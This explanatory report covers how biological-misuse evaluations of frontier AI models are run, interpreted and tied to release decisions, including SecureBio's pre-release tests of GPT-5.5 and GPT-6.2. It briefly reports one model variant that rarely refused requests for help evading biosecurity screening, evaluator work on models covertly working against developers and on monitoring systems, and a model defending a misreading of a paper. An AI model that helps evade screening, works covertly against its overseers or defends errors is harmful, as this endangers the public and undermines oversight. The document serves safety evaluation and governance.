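# Using biological-misuse evaluations as conditions for deploying AI models

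## What biological-misuse testing is and how a release could depend on it

Biological-misuse testing examines an AI model for abilities that could help someone cause deliberate biological harm. Companies, government institutes and nonprofits do this testing, mostly before a model's public release. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, developers use the findings to decide whether to strengthen safeguards, restrict access, increase monitoring or change their deployment plans. When a company's policy or a law requires one of those steps, the test becomes part of a release condition, which is a requirement that a developer must meet before offering a model to the public or to keep it on a market.

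Such a condition can restrict some of a model's abilities without blocking the whole release. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, August 2026) reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was withholding protein design and other research-biology abilities from general users of its most capable model.

The models in question are frontier models, a term with no settled definition. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, used it for highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They acknowledged the drawback that someone has to guess how dangerous a model might be before anyone knows whether the rules cover it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier models by capability alone, with no fixed threshold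 for size or computing power, and includes specialised models as well as general ones. Including specialised models matters in biology because a rule that followed Anderljung and colleagues' definition, which leaves out narrow models, would miss most design tools that learn from biological data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

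Biological uplift is how much more a person can do towards a biological task with a model than with ordinary tools such as web search. Its size therefore depends on the baseline. According to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, as of May 2025 OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021 and Anthropic with the online resources of 2023. If evaluators keep updating the baseline as everything else on the internet improves, each new model seems to add little, even though the total help available keeps growing. A fixed baseline avoids this, but over time it becomes a worse measure of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what other available models and tools already make possible. The Forum treats the choice as an open question.

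A capability evaluation tests what a model knows or can do, which is narrower than measuring uplift, the help a person gains from using it. Developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards or a halt. The Forum found slight variations on one threshold across its members' frameworks, which a model meets if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other resources. Each developer judges how much help counts as "significant".

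Safeguards are measures that limit misuse. The Frontier Model Forum groups them by function. Some limit what a model learns, some train it to refuse, some detect and block dangerous exchanges, and some control who may use which abilities. A last group supports defences outside the model, such as order screening by firms that make DNA.

### The kinds of test

In December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published a preliminary taxonomy of biological safety evaluations, which it sorted first by method and then by subject. There are three main methods:

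- Benchmark evaluations put a fixed set of questions or tasks to a model, so that evaluators can repeat the test and compare models.
- Red-team exercises have people, often experts, play the part of an adversary and probe a model interactively for harmful abilities or weak safeguards.
- Controlled studies give some participants the model and others only existing tools, and compare how the two groups do.

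The subjects are four:

- Scientific knowledge covers general biological facts and concepts.
- Scientific reasoning covers multi-step research work, such as reviewing literature or interpreting graphs.
- Hazardous biological knowledge covers the specialised knowledge behind a particular step towards a biological threat, practical know-how included.
- Automated processes covers whether a model can carry out steps by itself, as opposed to explaining them.

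Safeguard evaluations don't fit into a single category of this scheme. They test what harmful help still gets through when a model's protections are on. Evaluators run many of the other tests on a model after it has been trained to be useful but before its protections are added.

The Forum also listed 18 public documents from 2023 and 2024 that described or mentioned such tests. Twelve involved benchmarks, six involved red-teaming and six involved a controlled study, with some using two methods. Benchmarks, the most common method, are the easiest to repeat but the least direct measure of what people worry about, which is what a person could do with the model's help. Bengio and colleagues describe comprehensive studies of AI's effect on actual weapons development as rare, expensive and subject to legal and ethical limits.

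### What a finding can establish

NTI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, convene a working group for evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group starts from the premise that a list of methods does not settle what anyone may conclude from a result. NTI's overview of the group's work, *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, separates what evaluators examine from what their findings can establish.

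| What evaluators examine | What the finding can support | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying model | An estimate of its ability on the chosen tasks | Its ability with other tools or settings |
| A configured system (the model with its prompts, tools and settings) | An estimate of what that configuration can do | The effect of any change to the configuration |
| A set of safeguards | Whether those controls limit harmful help under the test conditions | Whether the model underneath lacks the ability |
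| Human performance | How access changed results for these participants on these tasks | The effect on other people, tasks or resources |

Suppose a model gives no useful answers on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. If the evaluators tested the finished product, including its filters, the result shows that the safeguards held under those conditions, not that the model lacks the knowledge. If they tested a version without safeguards, the result is evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, provided that the questions were sensitive enough to detect it and the evaluators drew out the model's best work. Neither test measures how much better a person would do with the model than without it, which requires comparing people who use the model with people who don't.

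The example also shows why it is harder to get evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability (rule-out evidence) than evidence that it has one (rule-in evidence). A clear success on a well-designed task is strong evidence of an ability, but a failure may only reflect a poor test. NTI notes that running a model at "high" instead of "max" reasoning effort can also change its score, and evaluators do not always report which setting they used. Two organisations can then publish different results for what looks like the same model.

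None of these evaluations directly measures biological risk. NTI holds that inferring risk from a score requires a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what setting they work in and how they would cause harm. It also requires evidence that the ability being tested removes or weakens an obstacle in the attacker's way, or makes the harm worse. A high score on a knowledge test may indicate little added risk if the attacker still lacks materials, hands-on skill or a laboratory. An ability to troubleshoot failed work may be stronger evidence of risk if it lets someone complete a step they otherwise couldn't.

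Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. This is impressive evidence that the model has an ability close to those that matter for biological misuse. But some experts still argue that the need for equipment and regulated materials, and the difficulty of carrying out complex procedures, would stop most novices. The study can't settle that dispute because it compared the model with experts, rather than comparing novices who had a model with novices who didn't.

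### From a test to a release

For a test to govern a release, evaluators first need access to the model, early enough for their findings to affect the decision and in a form close to what users would have. They then have to test the model and infer from its score how dangerous it is. A decision rule has to specify what action follows from that inference, and someone has to be able to make the developer take that action when it would prefer not to. If any of these steps fails, the release does not depend on the test.

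Anderljung and colleagues sketched a decision rule with four outcomes. A model with no assessed severe risk needs no extra restrictions. If the assessment is inconclusive, the developer releases the model but limits transfers of its parameters to risky parties and monitors it closely, perhaps for 12 months. If a model has some severe risks and some safe uses, the developer releases it with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users. If nobody can reduce the severe risks with enough confidence, the developer does not deploy the model.

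The inconclusive case has arisen in practice. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop weapons.

Conditions differ most in who can enforce them. The options that Anderljung and colleagues discussed fall into four levels of strength, and the same test could be used at any level.

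The weakest form of release condition is a company's own promise. The company sets the threshold, arranges the test and judges the result. It can revise its rule quickly as the science changes, but it can also do so because a competitor has just launched a product. A duty to test and publish the results removes some of that freedom, because outsiders can compare what the company found with what it then did. The company still decides whether to release the model.

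After a model is released, a regulator can go further by fining the developer or denying it access to the market. The European Union's AI Act already gives the European Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Such powers are less effective for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall copies already in circulation, even if a regulator orders it to.

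The strongest condition is prior approval, under which nobody may widely deploy the model until an authority has agreed. Anderljung and colleagues compared it with the rules for medicines, which companies may sell only after proper testing. They thought it justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate. They worried that early rules would be based on immature science and hard to change, that compliance costs would favour large incumbents, and that regulators would come to depend on the industry's expertise. They also suggested that approval at deployment might come too late, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally first. Some of the paper's 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. By later standards, it is odd that people inside the leading companies set out how a government might license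 them.

When the release condition is stronger, more depends on the test evidence. An ambiguous result may lead to some extra filters and a delay if the condition is a company's own promise, but it could keep a product off the market if the law requires prior approval. Legislators writing such a law would have to decide whether the developer must show that its model is safe or the authority must show that it is dangerous. Because it is hard to produce evidence that rules out a dangerous capability, that choice could determine the outcome in more cases than the test scores do.

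### Promises and institutes, 2023–2024

The first and weakest way of tying release to testing was a voluntary promise. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts. The fuller wording, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), covered national security concerns "such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas". It was the first time all seven had committed to outside testing, and KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* included a prediction that a government regulator or licenser might one day take over the testing.

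The companies agreed to test their models, but the White House fact sheet did not specify any test result that would require them to withhold a model. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, also pointed out that where the commitments mentioned particular systems, they applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, which excluded everything already on sale.

Governments began to build their own capacity to test models in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, when the United Kingdom and the United States each created an AI safety institute to evaluate advanced models. Evaluators were slow to get pre-release access, which lets them test a model before the public can use it. In April 2024, many companies had still not shared their most advanced models. At a second summit the next month, in Seoul, governments agreed to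 link such institutes in a network, and companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum then published a framework that included measures against misuse. By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its deployment, and their tests covered biology among other subjects.

These arrangements included biology from the beginning, for fairly good reasons. The worst outcomes would be widespread and hard to reverse, and the World Internet Conference contributors recommend testing for harms of that kind before deployment, with thresholds fixed in advance. Evaluators could also at least begin to examine the help that people feared a model would give, since lack of expertise had long been one of the barriers to biological weapons and evaluators can question a model about what it knows. And governments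 already required permission in this field. In the United States, as Anderljung and colleagues observed, most people who possess certain high-risk biological agents must register with the government and submit to inspections.

Biology is an awkward test case in other ways. Laws, treaties and the danger of publishing harmful information restrict what researchers can try, so they often measure how much a model helps with harmless procedures and infer how much it would help with dangerous ones. The abilities that could enable misuse also serve vaccine and drug research. A model's release is also only one place to intervene. The research organisation RAND proposed nine measures in August 2026, including tiered access to sensitive biological data, control over materials and better public health preparedness. Steph Guerra, the lead author, told Owens that AI's abilities in biology were advancing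 very fast but that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

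## Who tests the models, what access they get and what they publish

The company that built a model usually runs the first biological tests on it. Its staff get the model before anyone else, can run it without safeguards, and write the public report, called a model report, model card or system card. Outsiders check part of this work. Some work for government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successors to the two countries' AI safety institutes. Others work for specialist organisations such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.

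### The evaluators and their tests

A developer's own tests can cover a wide range of biological tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at life-science research, lists tests of protocol questions, laboratory troubleshooting, virology and general biorisk knowledge, along with several prediction tasks in molecular biology. Companies differ in how much they use automatically graded benchmarks, which made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in the model cards Epoch AI used for *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

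Outside organizations make many of the tests that developers run themselves. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited SecureBio's evaluations in model cards or risk frameworks. Mueller is SecureBio's executive director and Donoughe leads its AI work. SecureBio's best-known benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test on which o3 beat most experts. SecureBio also keeps several benchmarks private, on subjects such as molecular biology and human pathogens, and tests whether AI agents can complete parts of a research workflow by themselves.

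SecureBio licenses its tests to several developers and assesses their models before release. It has also given these developers lists of dangerous topics to filter out of training data. So it knows the systems well, but it sometimes tests models whose protections it helped design.

Government institutes can consult colleagues with classified knowledge of biological weapons, which most companies and nonprofits can't. This helps when a model's answer looks harmless to an ordinary biologist but would give an attacker information they lacked. But the institutes need developers to give them access. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive major new models before and after their release. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had worked with the British and American institutes. It also said that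 outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints (versions saved during development) and the final launch candidates.

CAISI also pays for outside expertise. Mueller and Donoughe mention that one small organisation has a CAISI contract for biological research and development, and a share in a contract to deliver biological evaluations to the European Union's AI Office. So when a company, CAISI and the AI Office all report on a model's biological capabilities, they may be relying partly on that organisation's tests, and a flaw in those tests could affect all three reports.

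### From contract to publication

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the contracts that outside testers sign. The testers agree to keep OpenAI's information confidential, including the terms of the contract, their own work product and the outputs of any model still unreleased when they want to publish. They may use their findings for non-commercial research, but only after OpenAI has approved the publication in writing. OpenAI says it reviews proposed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

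Under the rule about unreleased models, a tester whose findings persuaded OpenAI to shelve a model would need OpenAI's permission to tell anyone why. The public would therefore be less likely to hear about testing that stopped a release than about testing that had less effect.

By default, OpenAI gives testers the models it intends to release. When a test requires it, OpenAI also supplies "helpful-only" models, which it has trained to answer even harmful requests. Biosafety testers have used models with and without safeguards, and some testers in other fields have read the models' raw reasoning.

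The newest biological engagement shows how quickly this work happens. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it ran as follows:

- On October 26, 2026 SecureBio received access to OpenAI's new flagship model.
- On October 30 it delivered preliminary findings.
- On November 6 it received updated candidates for launch.
- On November 13 it delivered its final report.
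- On November 17 OpenAI released the model.
- On December 2 SecureBio published a summary and a technical report.

SecureBio had 18 days in all, but only a week with the updated candidates. It tested several variants of the same underlying model. One had no biological safeguards, which let SecureBio measure what the model could do. Another kept its trained refusals but ran without the classifiers, separate programs that scan exchanges and block dangerous ones. Others had the full safeguards planned for the public version.

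SecureBio found the model highly capable but saw no distinct jump from its predecessors. Its more important finding was that an early variant with the classifiers off rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, although earlier models had refused in the same situation. The variants with full protections refused throughout, so the classifiers were compensating for a weakness in the underlying model. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in that test.

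This is good evidence that an outside test can change a product before its launch. It also shows why testers need access to more than the finished version, which would have passed. But SecureBio had no power to delay the release. OpenAI decided both to fix the weakness and to launch four days after the final report. Everyone else could first read the findings 15 days after the launch.

Sometimes outsiders review a company's tests without running any themselves. While preparing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI ran large worst-case experiments that few organisations outside the major developers could have repeated, so it asked outside assessors to examine the methods and results. Their comments led to changes, and OpenAI says it recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. Such a review can catch a badly designed experiment, but the reviewers still have to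 trust the company's account of how the experiment was run and what it found.

Not every major model gets a published outside assessment. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent evaluation of that model's chemical and biological risks, although the company's own assessment relied largely on subjective evidence. The critique proposed that, at a minimum, Anthropic give an outside assessor all the non-public data behind its judgement and answer follow-up questions. SecureBio had already described such an arrangement in its report on an earlier Anthropic risk assessment.

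### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The push for this came mainly from worries that AI systems might act against their developers' wishes. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a model's final version shortly before public release comes too late for dangers that arise during development or internal use. This argument applies less to biological misuse by the public, who can use only the released version, but it does apply to theft of the model and to misuse by a company's own staff.

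Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced models. Six METR employees have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. However, it can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what falls within them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's examples of these categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, as quoted in Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic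 removed.

METR published two reports on Anthropic on November 5, under a broader right for the company to redact any non-public information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, describe how the redactions had affected the text, and disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

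A biological release condition needs an outside opinion on whether a model has crossed a threshold, but both reports concern the use of AI to speed up AI research. For biology, the more relevant evaluator of Anthropic's models is SecureBio, which Anthropic named alongside the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators other than METR get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, named four organisations. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out from their announcements, none has biology as its stated subject:

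- Apollo Research looks for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions.
- METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and plans to assess the systems that monitor its models.
- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce reviews OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

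The terms also fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable. Transluce has six weeks, OpenAI must approve the staff it sends, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, it may report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and its unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

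Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, in which six people worked at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

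### Who pays, who redacts and who can delay

| Arrangement | Money | Redaction | Control over publication | Biology in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers at OpenAI (2025 terms) | OpenAI offers payment to all; some decline | OpenAI reviews the text | Testers need OpenAI's written approval | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | Donations fund METR | Anthropic can require it within set categories | Anthropic has no veto | METR's November reports cover AI research instead |
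| Transluce at OpenAI | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI can request it for non-public information | No results on internal-only models | No |

Evaluators' dependence on companies for access to models is probably a bigger problem than payment. OpenAI says that it never makes payment depend on the result, but even evaluators that refuse payment need access. METR, for example, is funded by donations but receives access and free usage from the companies it assesses. An evaluator that publishes something unwelcome risks not being invited back, whether or not it is paid. Anthropic's criteria for independence bar evaluators from holding equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic has also promised a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding.

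Mueller and Donoughe write that SecureBio is funded by a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, government contracts, licence fees from developers and grants from the "Foundation Model Forum" (apparently the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers). Having several sources of income gives SecureBio some protection against pressure from any single company, but less against pressure from the industry as a whole.

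Government institutes avoid this difficulty because they are publicly funded. They can still lose access if a developer stops cooperating, unless the law requires the developer to provide it.

Control over when results are published may matter most when an evaluation is a condition for release. OpenAI can ask its embedded assessors to delay publication as well as to redact. A delay of a few weeks does little harm if the public only wants to understand a model, but it can make a report useless for influencing whether the company releases the model.

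### What model reports disclose

Most people can judge biological tests only from what developers publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks after consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard is a checklist for the report and does not grade the test, so a developer could satisfy every item while describing a poor test. Readers would then have a fair chance of noticing.

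The checklist has six parts. A report should explain which threat a test relates to and what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out. It should describe the questions and the grading, then state which version of the model the evaluators used, which safeguards were active and how they tried to get the model's best performance. Scores should come with a measure of uncertainty and a comparison, preferably to human experts. Finally, the report should say what evidence would have overturned the developer's conclusion, whether anyone disagreed, and how long the evaluators had to interpret the results before deployment.

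In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored each item separately, then all three settled disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were met in full by at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any report.

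Results for individual tests were weaker. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biorisk questions. The Claude report met 11 of 23 for its best-documented test, and the Gemini report met 5 of 19 for its best-documented test.

Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people, so a reader would have seen moderate progress. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on three more. One of those comparisons was rough, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

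The o3 report used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later ran the harder version it recommends, which requires the model to select every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached a ceiling, which hid a real improvement.

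None of the three reports gave example questions, full details of how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions under which the company would have changed its mind. The last omission is the most serious for a release decision, because without those conditions nobody outside the company can tell whether a worse score would have changed the decision.

The study has limits. Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped to write the STREAM standard, chose three of the most detailed reports of the time, all published before STREAM existed. They left out red-teaming and controlled studies with people, which may have been even harder to interpret. In the model cards that Epoch AI examined, benchmarks were the only evaluations whose results a reader could clearly interpret.

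Newer reports give more detail in some respects. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, pointed to the card's 16 pages on biological capabilities. OpenAI stated that one test used 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, and for another test it explained how the ability being tested might be relevant to a threat. The card also describes a simulated laboratory exercise, run by the outside group Sequitur Research, that used only benign organisms. STREAM calls for these kinds of detail, but nobody has yet shown that the newest reports as a whole meet more of its criteria.

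A model card also describes the model only at launch, and developers can change safeguards afterwards. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) therefore introduced regular tests of released models from ten developers, using 542 prompts that range from harmless biology to the most dangerous topics. Most results stayed flat between early October and early November, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%, so its launch report was by then out of date.

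### Secrecy and outside checking

Developers have good reasons to keep part of this work secret. A published test question could point an attacker towards a useful problem, and a detailed answer could help them solve it. Published questions can also end up in training data, and a model trained on them may then score well more from memory than from ability. Anthropic also gives a commercial reason, which is that some of the evidence would reveal how it trains its models.

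But a company that controls the evidence can also present it selectively. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. An AI developer could report only a model's scores with safeguards on, which would hide what the model can do without them. Secrecy also slows the science. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on evaluators' private judgement. It concerns the risk of losing control of AI, where methods are much less settled. McCaslin and colleagues see more agreement on thresholds in biology, so a private assessor there at least has a clearer question to answer.

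STREAM proposes third-party attestation, in which the developer leaves hazardous details out of the public report, gives them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publishes that body's statement on what it saw. Reed and colleagues counted a withheld detail as reported if the report included such a statement in its place. They also suggested publishing a single example question, with the dangerous parts removed, to show readers what kind of test it was without revealing the rest.

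Attestation works for hazardous material, but much of what the 2025 reports lacked was not hazardous. An attacker gains nothing from knowing a confidence interval, an expert baseline, how many days evaluators had or which overall result would have stopped a release. Commercial secrets are harder to handle because a company can describe almost anything as useful to its competitors. Anthropic gave that reason for its redactions to METR's report. If biological evaluators had METR's right to comment on redactions, they could at least tell readers whether the material a company removed was dangerous or embarrassing.

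## Knowledge tests, agent tasks and expert questioning

In April 2026, SecureBio assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by scoring it on expert-written questions, giving it computer-based tasks to carry out with software tools, and having biologists question it in open conversation. Evaluators can compare scores on the questions across models and over time. The tasks also produce scores, but these depend heavily on which tools the evaluators supply. The conversations produce a judgement, which depends on which biologists ask the questions.

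### How expert-written questions produce a score

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting in virology laboratories. A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how SecureBio made the test. Virologists, some recruited at a conference, contributed more than 500 problems from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each one double-blind, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

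SecureBio then had virologists answer questions in the fields where they said they were strongest, and they averaged 22.1%. Strict marking probably explains some of the low score, because an answer counts only if it selects every correct option. SecureBio's own explanation is that the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying that consensus. Models were surprisingly good at it, perhaps because their training data contains the views of the whole field.

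SecureBio compares a model with each virologist on the questions that virologist answered, and the model's percentile is the share of virologists it beats. A model can therefore get more than half the test wrong and still beat nearly every virologist. Beating the experts in this way shows that the model gives better written advice on these problems than a single specialist does, but not that the model, or a beginner with its help, could do the work.

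The test also leaves out overtly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, therefore describes the test as measuring relevant virology knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The developer used a version with 279 questions, ran only the 107 without images, and warned readers not to treat the result as a score on the whole test.

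In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) object that existing benchmarks focus almost entirely on whether a model gives right answers, not on whether it helps more than traditional sources would. They add that attackers differ in skill and that important parts of an attack are not biological. In their pilot, they put 1,010 open-ended prompts to a model they did not name. Fifteen specialists in biology, biosecurity or covert operations rated the answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to the public and how likely a user would be to accept them.

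Having specialists rate a model's answers comes closer to measuring what people want to know, but it takes a lot of work. In one exercise, each specialist rated roughly 200 to 400 answers, and someone would have to repeat this for every new model. Automatically graded questions take less work, and Epoch AI considers them the only kind of test that makes it easy to compare scores across companies and over time.

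### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. The filters that block biological content were off during that time, but the model kept the refusals it had learned in training. Many of the results are therefore harder to interpret, because SecureBio was testing neither the public product nor a model with all its protections removed.

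It ran four sets of questions on the newer version:

| Test | Subject | Score | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting in virology | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on pathogens of high concern | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Biology | Rare knowledge held by a few specialists | 53.2% | 4.9% |

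GPT-5.5's 52.0% on the virology test was the highest score SecureBio had recorded on it, and the model outperformed every virologist who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to do so. GPT-5.5 also beat all the experts on the two tests of laboratory methods, and all but one on World Class Biology. That expert had answered only two questions.

SecureBio gives the virology score a margin of plus or minus 0.3 percentage points, based on at least ten runs of the test. This margin seems to describe how much the model's score varies between runs. It can't show how well the test's 322 questions represent virology. If the questions were a random sample of the problems virologists meet, the standard error on a score of 52% would be nearly three points. This sampling error matters less for comparing two models on the same questions than for judging a model's general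 skill in virology.

The agent tasks test what a model can do when it plans and uses software by itself. One set, ABC-Bench, has three tasks that combine biology with programming. GPT-5.5 matched or exceeded its predecessor, GPT-5.4, on all three and beat the median expert, but it didn't set a record on any of them. It reasoned well about the biology but sometimes made simple errors in its code. The other set, ABLE, has nine tasks in which the model must choose and operate specialised biological AI tools. GPT-5.5 performed about as well as other leading models on the attempts it didn't refuse, but it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the results.

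Success on computer-based tasks doesn't automatically carry over to a laboratory. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes one check on this from June 2025, in which an older OpenAI model directed a laboratory robot while a human assistant supplied instructions and photographs. Mueller reports in a note published with an essay by Donoughe that the procedure worked, but this was a single demonstration on standard equipment. The same work on ABC-Bench found that models do best, and beat experts, on well-documented tasks that consist mostly of writing code, and that they perform closer to the experts' level on tasks that need biological creativity.

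Three SecureBio biologists with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking with the two versions. They wanted to learn how willing the model was to answer high-risk questions and how much it knew.

The biologists' most striking observation involved an unpublished study. Given the study's samples and aim, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched those the scientists went on to run. It also correctly interpreted two figures from the study. That sort of ability would be hard to measure with a fixed set of questions. The biologists also caught the model misreading a published paper and defending the mistake until one of them pointed it out.

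On dangerous subjects, the model usually discussed concepts but withheld practical detail, though some of the safer answers it gave instead still contained information with harmful uses. SecureBio inferred that withholding practical detail probably limits how much the model helps novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from its advice on research direction and design tools. It concluded overall that the model's potential to help experts plan sophisticated work "remains a critical biosecurity consideration".

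The part about experts has fairly good support, because experts asked the questions. No novices took part, so the part about novices is an educated guess. SecureBio said it had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get around the protections. In the specialities of two of the three biologists, the model refused so often that they couldn't find the limits of its knowledge.

### How refusals distort a score

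Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly. Its raw score, which counts refusals as failures, is 36%. Its refusal-corrected score excludes the refused questions, so it is 36 out of 60, or 60%.

The raw score estimates how much correct help a user of that configuration would get, and the corrected score estimates how often the model is right when it answers. If the model had answered all 100 questions, it could have scored anywhere from 36% to 76%. The corrected score would be a good estimate of that result only if the refused questions were about as hard for the model as the rest. There is little reason to expect this, since models tend to refuse the more hazardous questions.

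This range becomes very wide when a model refuses many questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had a higher corrected score than GPT-5.5 on the pathogen test, but that score was based on the fewer than 10% of questions it didn't refuse. SecureBio puts a warning sign next to such results on its charts. GPT-5.5 refused no questions on the virology test, so its raw and corrected scores there are the same.

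The choice of how to score refusals can also change which model looks more capable. On World Class Biology, GPT-5.4 had a corrected score of 57.2%, above GPT-5.5's 53.2%. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions, and counting those as failures lowers its score to about 48%, while GPT-5.5 stays above 50%. GPT-5.4 might therefore be the more knowledgeable model, even though GPT-5.5 would give a user more correct answers.

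It isn't obvious what counts as a refusal on agent tasks. GPT-5.5 sometimes said it couldn't help, then did part of the task. On one ABLE task, it stated a refusal in every run and still earned points. SecureBio's corrected score excludes every run with a refusal statement, so it leaves out some of the help the model gave. Here the raw score better reflects what a user would have received.

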